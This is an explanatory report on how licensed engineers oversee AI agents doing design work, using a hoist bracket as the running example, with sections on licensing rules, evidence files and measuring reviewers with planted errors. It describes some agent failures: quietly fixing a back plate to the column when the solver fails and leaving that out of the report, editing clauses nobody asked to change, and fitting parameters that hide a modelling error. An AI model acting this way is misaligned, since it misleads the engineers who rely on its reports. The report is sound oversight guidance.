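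The planted errors should resemble those the firm worries about. For the bracket, these might be a load of 490 N in the plan, a missing bolt in the list of supports, or a command that deletes the wrong project folder. If all the planted errors are glaring, the measured catch rate will be too high. The harness must prevent planted errors from taking effect, so a wrong drawing never reaches the workshop.

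Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. The chance of catching all of them follows the same formula as a chain of independent steps, pⁿ, so a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors has about a 4 percent chance of catching 30 out of 30. A perfect score on 30 errors is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 90 percent, but a perfect score on five is not, because a reviewer who catches only 60 percent would achieve it about 8 percent of the time. At one planted error a week, 30 take seven months, so a firm may have to combine the results of several reviewers, though the average can hide one who misses most of the errors.

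Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases to measure how much workload contributes to misses. Reviewers with plenty of time work out the right decisions, and the firm compares these with what people catch under their normal workload.

Planted errors may also improve attention by making problems less rare. Feedback could help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain some of that increase, since the study had no group without feedback.

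If reviewers keep missing planted commands even with fewer approval prompts and better information, the firm should not count their approval as a safeguard. It should remove the agent's permission to run those commands and have a person run them when needed.

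## When must a qualified engineer take responsibility for the work?

In the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer must take responsibility for work that the law reserves to the profession, such as designing a building's structure. Using an AI agent does not change this. But many engineers work outside the licensing system, especially in manufacturing, where approval may come from the company, a government agency or an independent assessor. For work that needs a licence, it is difficult to determine how involved the engineer must be while the agent is working.

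### Licences and seals

An engineering licence gives a person the legal right to practise. Each US state has its own licensing board, and someone who qualifies through education, experience and exams becomes a professional engineer, or PE. A PE can then use a seal, which is a stamp or electronic mark showing their name, licence number and state. The seal and signature on a drawing identify the person responsible for it.

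The *Model Law* (2023) is a template for state laws from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, the association of US licensing boards. It has no legal force until a state adopts it. Under the model law, a board can fine engineers, or suspend or revoke their licences, if they seal work that they neither prepared nor had under their responsible charge.

Only some documents need a seal. But according to the construction organisation CSI (2024), state laws typically require a licensed person to be in charge of all work that counts as professional practice, at every stage of a project. So an agent's load calculation typically needs a licensed person in charge even if nobody will seal the spreadsheet.

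In *The Standard* (2026), the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors considered whether an unlicensed person may work out the loads on a building from the construction documents, design the roof or floor members, and issue drawings for buying and installing them. The board answered that this is engineering practice and requires a licence. The opinion does not mention AI, but the answer would presumably be the same if the unlicensed person had an agent do the calculations. The activities the board considered correspond to steps 2, 3 and 7 of the bracket job.

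### What responsible charge requires

The model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Unlicensed employees may contribute if a licensed engineer is in responsible charge and verifies their work, but they may not make the final designs or decisions.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership organisation, gives a fuller definition in *Responsible Charge* (2017, last revised 2019). The engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and must either make the engineering decisions personally or have supervisory direction and control over those who do. NSPE adds that reviewing documents after others have prepared them is not responsible charge if the engineer was not involved in the design and development.

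NSPE cannot suspend a licence, but some states have rules similar to its own. Under the Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work*, the engineer must have and use the authority to change or reject both the work in progress and the final product. The engineer does this through a "continuous process" of examining and directing the work as it develops. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* defines the term by the extent of the engineer's control and by the decisions that only a professional engineer can make. This rule may leave engineers more room than Nebraska's to delegate routine steps.

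North Carolina has removed the word "employee" from its rule, according to the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024). The engineer must now have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. This standard is easier to apply to an AI agent, which is not an employee.

Responsible charge differs from an independent check because the engineer in responsible charge must have been involved in the design, while an independent checker should not have produced it. An engineer who first sees the bracket when it is finished may be a good independent checker, but someone else has to be in responsible charge.

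### A design delivered overnight

Suppose an engineer gives the bracket job to an agent in the evening and finds a finished drawing the next morning. Whether the engineer was in responsible charge depends on what they did before and after the run.

At one extreme, the engineer forwards the client's email to the agent, which chooses the steel, the supports and the weld size. The next morning, the engineer reads the drawing for ten minutes and seals it. NSPE's definition rules this out because the engineer took no part in the design.

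A more careful engineer sets the load, the supports, the steel, the 118 MPa stress limit and the dimensions that the agent may change. The harness stops the agent from going beyond these limits. The next morning, the engineer reviews the agent's choices, checks the stress by hand and has the agent revise anything unsatisfactory.

There is a good case that this is enough, because the engineer made the decisions on which the bracket's safety mainly depends and can still reject the result. Nobody expects an engineer to watch an optimisation program try every shape, and senior engineers do not watch junior colleagues constantly. NSPE's definition allows others to make decisions under the engineer's direction.

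The case against it is that the agent may face a decision nobody foresaw. For example, if the solver fails to converge with the two bolts modelled realistically, the agent might fix the whole back plate to the column and carry on. The harness could treat this as an ordinary repair, although it changes how the bracket carries the load. A junior engineer might realise they should ask the supervisor about the change. Nebraska's rule calls for someone to examine the work in progress, and nobody is doing that at three in the morning. When NSPE allowed others to make decisions, it may also have meant only people, since it wrote the definition before agents could do this kind of work.

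On balance, the texts don't allow review to be the engineer's only involvement, but they leave room for unattended work within limits the engineer has set. Neither NSPE's definition nor the North Carolina board's guidelines on AI set a maximum time between the engineer's checks. The engineer would have a stronger case if the agent stopped for approval of the set-up before running the overnight simulations, and stopped again before starting the drawing.

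Under the North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the engineer must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in the work. This is a useful test of whether the engineer controlled those decisions. An engineer who can say only that the agent chose to fix the whole back plate in the model did not control that decision.

Late reviews can also miss changes that nobody requested. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, describes a trainee who asks a chatbot to adapt a standard specification to a project. The senior engineer checks the project-specific sections and approves the document, but the chatbot has also altered a standard clause. The error leads to a costly change to the contract. Software that compares the two versions would have shown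 the edit.

### An ethics case about AI-generated plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review the drafts but has retired. Engineer A uses an unfamiliar AI program to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and uses design tools to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure.

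Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied wording. The ethics board concluded that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, but it criticised the engineer for other reasons, including uploading the client's private information without permission.

The plans received only a cursory review. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The ethics board concluded that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans. It did not consider the use of AI unethical in itself.

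The finding on the report gives some support to later review, because Engineer A checked the draft after the AI wrote it. But Engineer A was already involved in the work, having supplied the information and observed the site for more than a year. Published facts about a contaminant are also easier to check than a new design.

For technical work, the ethics board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges its recommendations and accepts the result only after understanding it. The careful version of the overnight job could meet this standard.

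The ethics board based its finding that the review was inadequate partly on the errors the client discovered. But a review that hasty would have been inadequate even if the design had been correct, so a lack of complaints is not enough to show that a firm's engineers are in responsible charge.

The ethics board is inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it treats the AI's contribution as significant enough to warrant disclosure, but it concludes that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it.

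### How licensing boards treat AI

Licensing bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible when AI does some of the work, but they differ on how closely the engineer must supervise it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors takes a relatively permissive view in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The board treats AI as a software tool and asks engineers to review its outputs for completeness and accuracy, and not to use it on projects in which they lack competence. The opinion does not discuss supervision while the software is running, though the board's general rules still apply.

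North Carolina's guidelines, which the board approved in July 2025, are much stricter. Engineers must control the data that goes into the AI, review work in progress and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

The guidelines don't specify whether the requirement to reproduce the output means that an engineer must confirm that the design works or must be able to find the same design without the agent. For the bracket, an engineer can recalculate the stress by hand. For a design like the stent, an engineer could rerun the final simulation without the agent but would be unlikely to arrive at the same shape. Agents can still find unusual designs if the engineer only has to confirm that they work, but much of the benefit of using an agent is lost if the engineer must be able to find the same design.

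At the national level, NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on AI, which says that licensed engineers must oversee and validate all critical processes and independently check results before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares the statement with Idaho's engineers but notes that it is not Idaho law or rule. NCEES also urges boards to develop their own guidelines or rules, so requirements may come to differ more between states.

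Some regulators are unsure whether the existing model fits. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), writing as executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm has produced.

### Canadian guidance

Engineers must be actively involved in their subordinates' work, including any work done with AI, before they take responsibility for it, according to PEO's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2025). Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), the province's regulator, posted the document in November 2025. It adopted the text from British Columbia's regulator, whose version is Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024).

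On projects with safety or environmental risks, engineers should not rely on AI outputs unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind them. This is hard to apply to a language model, because its written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. An engineer can still understand the equations, inputs and assumptions well enough to judge whether the result is right. That would be a sensible way to meet the requirement, but the guidance does not state that it is enough.

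PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most tools based on language models. It asks instead for closer oversight and independent review of the output. Engineers must also tell clients, regulators or others concerned when AI use materially influences the work. They cannot blame the software for their results or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

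### Positions of engineering organisations

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) argues in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. An ASCE article (2025) adds that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence. An agent makes this easier by producing professional-looking calculations and drawings in a field the engineer barely knows.

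NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also called for holding people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the same standards as professional licensure. The current version adds people who deploy such systems. This is a proposal and does not by itself require an AI company to employ licensed engineers.

An NSPE workgroup is studying how AI, including AI agents, affects engineers' obligations. According to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, a webinar in October 2026, the workgroup is consulting universities, engineering firms, insurers and lawyers. It plans to turn the results into guidance and is exploring policy recommendations.

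The research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) interviewed 21 people for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They included engineering executives, public clients, software vendors, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. All these groups held that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver, however they use AI.

The institute chose the participants for their experience and does not claim that the results represent opinion across the profession. Some participants may also benefit from this view, because a software vendor has less to pay for if the engineer is responsible. The participants' agreement shows what an engineer can expect from clients and regulators, but not whether the arrangement is fair.

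### Engineers in manufacturing

Many US states have an industrial exemption that lets engineers design products for a manufacturer without a licence, though the details vary by state. An engineer at a car company might therefore never seal a drawing, while a consultant who designs a bridge must have a licence.

NCEES does not exempt manufacturing in its model law, and it counts the design of products and machines as engineering if they could affect public safety. The model law requires engineering firms to have a certificate, but firms that do engineering only for themselves do not need one. That certificate is separate from an individual engineer's licence, so a manufacturer has to check its own state's law.

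The lifting bracket is a borderline case. If a manufacturer sells it as part of a hoist, the exemption may apply. If a consultant designs it for a factory, or if it puts a new load on a column that supports the roof, the state may require a licensed engineer. Even under an exemption, the manufacturer has to follow product and workplace safety law and may be liable for injuries.

### Approvals in aviation and functional safety

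In aviation, the approval comes from the government or someone acting for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises experienced people, called Designated Engineering Representatives, to approve technical data within set limits, and it can withdraw that authority. A representative may, for example, approve the stress analysis of a bracket in an aircraft cabin.

Some representatives work for the manufacturer whose data they approve. The FAA can also delegate approvals to an organisation, whose staff make the findings. This gives the FAA access to people who know the design well, but exposes them to pressure from their employer. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated approvals in 2020 and strengthened protection against interference with the staff who make them.

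Functional safety concerns systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as the trip that stops the hoist. The international standard IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which people who did not do the work judge whether the system is safe enough. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For safety functions that rarely have to act, each higher level reduces the allowed chance of failure by a factor of ten.

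The assessors must be more independent at higher levels. For the design of the safety system itself, the minimum is as follows:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Who must make the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | An independent department or organisation |
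| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | An independent organisation |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice depends on factors such as how new and complex the design is and how much experience the firm has with similar designs. The hoist trip in the earlier example failed one time in 100, which is at the edge of SIL 1. A competent colleague who had not worked on the trip could assess it. A second agent could help that colleague look for faults, but it could not replace the independent person.

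### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, watch for overreliance, disregard the output and stop the system. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

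An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply, or in certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that only helps an engineer draw the bracket would generally not be high-risk on either of these grounds, but one that controls a safety function at a waterworks could be.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article does not require a licensed engineer's seal, and national rules on engineering work apply separately.

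### Why does the responsible party have to be a person?

One reason to make a qualified engineer responsible is competence. The engineer may recognise that a stress is implausible or that the bracket will get wet every night. A licence is only partial evidence of competence, because an engineer who designs roads may know little about welded brackets. Agents may also become better than most engineers at some calculations. For a standard part with a long record of measured results, a firm could then reasonably rely on software for the calculation and have people decide whether the part suits the job.

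The competence argument also weakens if engineers fall out of practice, and a law that requires their signature does not prevent that. Longo and colleagues warn that engineers could remain fully accountable by law while losing the skill they need to exercise that accountability.

The need for independence justifies a separate check, but not necessarily a human one. An engineer who reads only the agent's report may accept the agent's assumptions along with its conclusion. A simple program that compares the solver's load with the signed requirements depends less on those assumptions. People still have an advantage when the requirements may be wrong, because they can visit the factory or ask the client what the bracket is for.

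Accountability is the strongest reason to require a person. A licensing board can fine engineers or revoke their licences, which gives them a personal reason to refuse unsafe work even when their employer wants it finished. A company can also be sued or fined, but citing a personal legal duty may help an employee resist pressure. Neither the duty nor the threat of punishment improves a design if the engineer lacks the time to examine it or the authority to change it.

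### Can a signature make the engineer a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, the operators took much of the blame, although the design of the systems around them had contributed to the accident.

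An engineer who signs an agent's work could end up in the same position. If a firm's agents produce 200 designs a week and one engineer has to seal them all, the engineer has 12 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. The seal then mainly identifies someone to blame. Approval fatigue makes this worse. The engineer cannot escape discipline by blaming the software.

The rules on responsible charge offer engineers some protection, because they forbid an engineer to seal work he or she did not control and so provide a legal reason to refuse. But an engineer who refuses bears the consequences and may fear losing the job. Under the model law, a firm is responsible for its employees' conduct, but the engineers it employs remain responsible too. Longo and colleagues note that the builders and users of an AI system often share liability for its errors. PEGNL leaves legal liability to the courts, so a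 disciplinary finding against an engineer does not decide who pays for the damage.

The scapegoat objection is a good reason not to ask for a signature from someone who lacks control over the design, but a weaker reason to do without a responsible engineer, because removing the signature would not give anyone more control. The firm should limit how many designs each engineer signs and give engineers the time and authority to reject them. Someone else should answer for matters the engineer cannot control, such as an unannounced model update or a faulty permission setting in the harness.

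## What evidence does an engineer need before signing an agent's work?

The engineer needs to see every decision that affects whether the bracket is safe, and to check the most important ones against something the agent did not produce. The agent's final report rarely makes this possible. It might give a peak stress of 104 MPa and a limit of 118 MPa, but leave out that the solver failed with realistic bolts and that the agent then modeled the whole back plate as fixed to the column.

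### Where the work of checking goes

People use agents so that they don't have to watch every step, but someone still has to verify the work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the reduced-supervision paradox. Before the run, people must decide what the agent may do. During the run, the harness must record enough to reconstruct it, and afterwards someone must check the result.

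Shi and DiFranzo describe two ways this can fail. In compression, a short summary covers many steps and hides the one that decided the result. In substitution, the agent that did the work also supplies the explanation and tests that people use to justify that work.

In a review of 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its records of actions, but only six showed where checkpoints came and four showed that the checker was independent. One person did most of the classification, the sample was not random, and the systems may have unpublished controls. Still, an engineer will probably find it easier to get a long activity log than proof of an independent check.

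An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for that proof. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their finished work more than 99 percent of the time, and when a check reported an error, the error was real 93 percent of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents fixed only about half of the real errors they found.

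### Scaling the evidence to the risk

Simulation engineers already have a method for deciding how much evidence is enough. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The more a decision relies on a model, and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision, the more credible the model has to be. A seminar by CompBioMed, a European research project on computational medicine, sets out the steps, which also suit the bracket:

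1. State the question of interest, which is the decision or concern itself, whatever model is used. Can this bracket carry a 500 kg hoist without bending permanently?
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role alongside the other evidence. The simulation predicts the peak stress under a vertical load. It does not cover sideways pulls, fatigue or corrosion.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of an error.
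4. Set credibility goals, such as the largest acceptable error from the mesh.
5. Plan the checks, carry them out, and judge whether the model is credible for this use.

*Credibility is everything*, from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, recommends defining the question first because it sets the boundaries of the investigation. Slides on the IMAG wiki suggest changing the context of use if the planned checks prove impossible. For example, if nobody can show that the simulation handles the bolts correctly, the engineer can size them by another method and use the simulation only for the arm.

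A physical test reduces the model's influence. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) gives an example in which a model identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant part for fatigue testing. The model could still pick the wrong size, but a physical test then measures the part's strength. Similarly, a workshop that tests the bracket under load before use relies less on the simulation than one that doesn't. The consequences of an error are serious in both workshops, because the hoist hangs above people.

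V&V 40 predates agents that can set up simulations, but its method doesn't depend on who built the model. The consequences of the hoist falling are the same when an agent builds the model, but using an agent changes how much of the evidence comes from the same source as the result.

ESRD objects in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that such standards require evidence that people carried out the right activities, which does not show how accurate the predicted stress is. ESRD sells simulation software, so it has an interest in the argument, but the distinction matters with agents because they can write a long credibility report in minutes. The evidence should therefore include, wherever possible, a number the engineer can compare with a limit.

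### An evidence file for the bracket

| Item | What it contains | An error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements with sources | The hoist's data sheet for the load, and the client's drawing for the 150 mm arm | The agent counted the load but left out the hoist's own weight |
| Assumptions with authors | Each assumption, marked as the client's, the engineer's, the agent's or a software default | The agent fixed the whole back plate to the column |
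| Input files and software versions | The exact files behind the reported stress, and the matching drawing revision | The stress belongs to an earlier shape |
| Mesh refinement study | The peak stress on three meshes | A coarse mesh underestimates the peak |
| Force and moment balance | Support reactions of 4.9 kN and 735 N·m | The load is 490 N, or the arm is too long |
| Hand calculation by another method | The bending stress in the arm and the tension in the bolts | The arm has the wrong thickness, or the model has no bolts |
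| Failed runs | Each run that crashed or missed a limit, and what the agent changed next | The agent simplified the physics to get a result |
| Open doubts | Questions that nobody has settled, such as sideways pulls or nightly hosing | The design ignores a real hazard |

The second item has to include the agent's own choices. The log in the GEOS study, for example, recorded the harness's defaults but not the values the language model had chosen.

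To check the balance, the engineer should compare the support forces with the signed requirements rather than the solver's input. If the input contains a load of 490 N, the support forces will add up to 490 N even if the requirements specify a different load. The engineer should also check the moment, because measuring the arm from the wrong face changes the moment but not the force.

Neither balance shows whether the supports are realistic, because a fully fixed plate holds up the same load as two bolts. A hand calculation can help here. Suppose both bolts sit 100 mm above the lower edge of the back plate, and the plate pivots on that edge. Ignoring the initial tightening, the bolts together carry a tension of about

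735 N·m / 0.1 m = 7,350 N,

or 3.7 kN each. If the agent fixed the whole plate, its model has no bolt forces to compare with this figure, which reveals the simplification.

### Why the mesh study needs three meshes

ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) includes a standard for solid mechanics that covers calculation verification, such as mesh studies. A bracket can meet the stage gate's limits of 118 MPa peak stress and a 5 percent change between meshes, and still be overstressed.

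Suppose the agent halves the element size twice, and the peak stress goes from 102 to 110 to 115 MPa. The last change is 4.5 percent and the stress is below the limit, so the bracket passes. But the changes are shrinking slowly, from 8 to 5 MPa, which is a factor of 1.6. If they continue to shrink at that rate, finer meshes will add another

5/1.6 + 5/1.6² + 5/1.6³ + … = 5 / (1.6 − 1) ≈ 8 MPa.

The stress would settle at about 123 MPa, above the limit. With only two meshes, the engineer could not have calculated the rate.

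At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the computed stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined, because the theoretical stress there is infinite. The agent has to model the corner's real radius before anyone can use the peak value.

### A wrong model that matched the measurements

*LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (Castro, Schuchert and colleagues, 2026) shows why some of the evidence must come from outside the agent's work. The researchers wrote a detailed guide that agents used to build a model of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide using electricity. Models built from the finished guide agreed closely with one in COMSOL, a commercial simulation program.

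The researchers also planted one error in each of four copies of a late draft of the guide and had Claude Opus 4.8 build a model from each copy.

| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The agent corrected it |
| Wrong units, which made some coefficients 30 times too large | The agent corrected it |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The agent corrected it after a hint from a person |
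| Missing correction for diffusion through a porous material | The agent never found it |

The agent found the sign and unit errors because they contradicted other parts of the guide. The diffusion error appeared consistently throughout, so the agent had no contradiction to notice. The calculation converged at every stage, and electric charge balanced almost perfectly.

The model reproduced the device's measured behaviour because the agent had adjusted the reaction parameters to fit the measurements, and this hid the error. One parameter came out 41 percent lower than in the other models. One diagnostic value was at the edge of its expected range, but the agent explained it using a conductivity value that was also wrong.

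The test included only one run per error, so it can't show how often agents miss such mistakes. Castro and colleagues recommend comparing the model with an independent one, a simple case with a known answer, or a measurement not used for fitting. Repeating the job from the same guide is not enough. In six runs without human checkpoints, agents produced almost identical models from the correct guide, but they could agree just as closely on a wrong model.

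For the bracket, the outside evidence could be a strain measurement from a load test. In the stent study, it came from an independent model, which showed drawbacks that the agent's simulations had left out.

### What the engineer should check personally

The engineer who signs should personally confirm the load, supports and material, read every assumption the agent made, do the hand calculation and settle any remaining doubts. These checks are few, and they often depend on facts outside the files. Doing them also helps the engineer answer questions about the design, which is part of the duty of signing.

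Software can compare file versions, add up the support forces and check the drawing's dimensions against the CAD model. A second agent can search the failed runs for any change to the loads, supports or limits, and the engineer can then examine those changes.

Such a search can be thorough. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code. Automatic checks stopped 18, and a reviewing model rejected 46 of the remaining 47. The test somewhat favoured that model, because 11 of the defects came from objections it had raised in earlier work. Other reviewing models caught as few as 31, and some rejected many sound changes.

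AI reviewers are less dependable when code is wrong only because it breaks a convention of its field. In a small experiment reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they found some planted bugs every time and never found others. One function used the wrong method to interpolate interest rates. In all five reviews, the AI reviewers criticised something else and declared the function correct. An engineer who delegates a check should therefore write down the relevant convention, such as where the client measures the arm.

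Sampling is suitable for repetitive work in which an error costs little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error costs ten hours. If the check finds every error, it saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above

27 / 600 = 4.5 percent.

If the checker catches only 44 percent of errors, the threshold rises to about 10 percent. An engineer could use this calculation to decide whether to check the layout of a drawing, where a mistake means an hour of redrawing. It doesn't justify skipping the check of a hoist's load, because an error there could kill someone.

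### How well do people find planted errors?

People find errors faster in work they helped to produce. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants searched for planted errors in code. They took an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds with code they had written themselves, 2 minutes 33 seconds with code they had produced using a language model, and 4 minutes 8 seconds with unfamiliar code. They also found more errors in the code they had written themselves than in the code they had produced using the model. An engineer who first sees an agent's design after it is finished is probably most like the participants searching unfamiliar code.

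Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the correct ratings. Experts also miss errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper. In the same trial, 68 percent of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

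A longer review is not necessarily a better one. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Participants looked up to 60 percent longer at code labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of it. Their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading, and the study did not measure how many faults they found.

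Extra material also takes up the reviewer's time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which reviews took 5.5 percent longer when reviewers saw AI-generated fixes, partly because they felt responsible for checking them. The increase disappeared when Meta hid the fixes behind a click. The evidence file for the bracket could open with the eight items and keep the full logs one click away.

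### Twenty designers and an engine bracket

*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to the bracket job. Twenty people with mechanical engineering training, from students to professionals, designed a bracket for a ship's engine. They entered the loads, supports and clearances, and an Autodesk program generated the shapes. None had used the program before.

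All five designers who worked without support entered the loads incorrectly, and none of their final brackets passed the researchers' stress analysis. The other 15 received questions or suggestions from what they believed was an AI assistant, although a person was controlling it. Of these 15, eight entered the loads correctly and 11 produced a bracket that passed.

Useful questions made designers picture the real part. A question about the engine's environment led one designer to consider sideways forces from the ship's movement. But a vague question about what would happen if the loads were wrong led another to replace a correct load with a wrong one.

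The groups were small, and experienced users might have done better without help. The study also tested how people define a problem, not how they review a finished design. Still, it suggests that the evidence file should include specific questions for the engineer, such as which side of the bracket carries the weight, as well as a request for approval.

### Do engineers keep the skill to judge?

An engineer who leaves the design work to agents may gradually lose the ability to judge it, and a new engineer may never develop that ability. The second problem has better experimental evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

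The group with the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without the assistant learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. The quiz also came right after the task, so it did not measure how much anyone would remember months later.

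*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in randomized trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved participants' results on tasks such as mathematics and reading. When they then worked without it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had not had help.

The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a growth in 22.4 percent of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. But this doesn't prove that they lost skill, because the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the change differed, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

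*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. A firm can test its own engineers without waiting for that proof.

### Can engineers train to check?

Perhaps engineers can learn to find errors without doing all the design work. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues tried this with 917 students in an introductory programming course in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026). When an AI assistant wrote correct code, the system replaced it with a version that had a small bug. Students often repaired these bugs directly in the code, and many later said they had become more careful about checking.

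However, the system also ran tests and told the students which ones had failed, so they practised repairing visible failures. An engineer with a finished bracket first has to notice that something is wrong. The study did not test whether the students later found more errors without such help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another trial, in which short training courses for scientific reviewers brought only modest improvements.

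Training should therefore include silent failures, and the firm should measure the results. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends testing people on planted errors without their usual automatic checker, much as nuclear reactor operators have to handle simulated emergencies to keep their qualification. The tests should count false alarms as well as missed errors. A standard score that combines the two is

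d′ = z(share of errors caught) + z(1 − share of good work rejected),

where z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44 percent of errors with 10 percent false alarms, would score about 1.1. A reviewer who caught 70 percent but rejected 27 percent of good work would score the same, having become more suspicious without getting better at telling good work from bad. Catching 90 percent with 10 percent false alarms would take a score of about 2.6.

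A firm could test its engineers this way twice a year on a set of bracket designs. If scores without the automatic checks fall, the engineers need more practice.

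## Where in the workflow should a person decide?

A checkpoint belongs where a person can still prevent a serious error that software would miss. Unnecessary checkpoints take reviewers' attention away from necessary ones, so a firm has to choose where to put them. Five tests help with that choice, and a short calculation shows whether a particular review is worth its cost.

### Five tests for a step

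| Test | A person should decide if | Example from the bracket job |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would an error be? | It could injure someone or cost far more than the review | A wrong load could bring down the hoist |
| Can people undo it? | Undoing it would be slow, expensive or impossible | The workshop has cut the steel |
| Would software find it? | There is no fixed rule or independent value to compare with | The model fixes the whole back plate instead of two bolts |
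| Does the request leave a choice open? | Two reasonable readings lead to different designs | The 150 mm arm could start at the column or at the back plate |
| Is the case new? | Neither the agent nor the checks have a record on similar work | The client wants the bracket in aluminium |

No single test can determine where a person should decide. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but harmless, so it doesn't need a person's approval. Nor does checking for stresses above 118 MPa, which are dangerous but which a script can catch every time.

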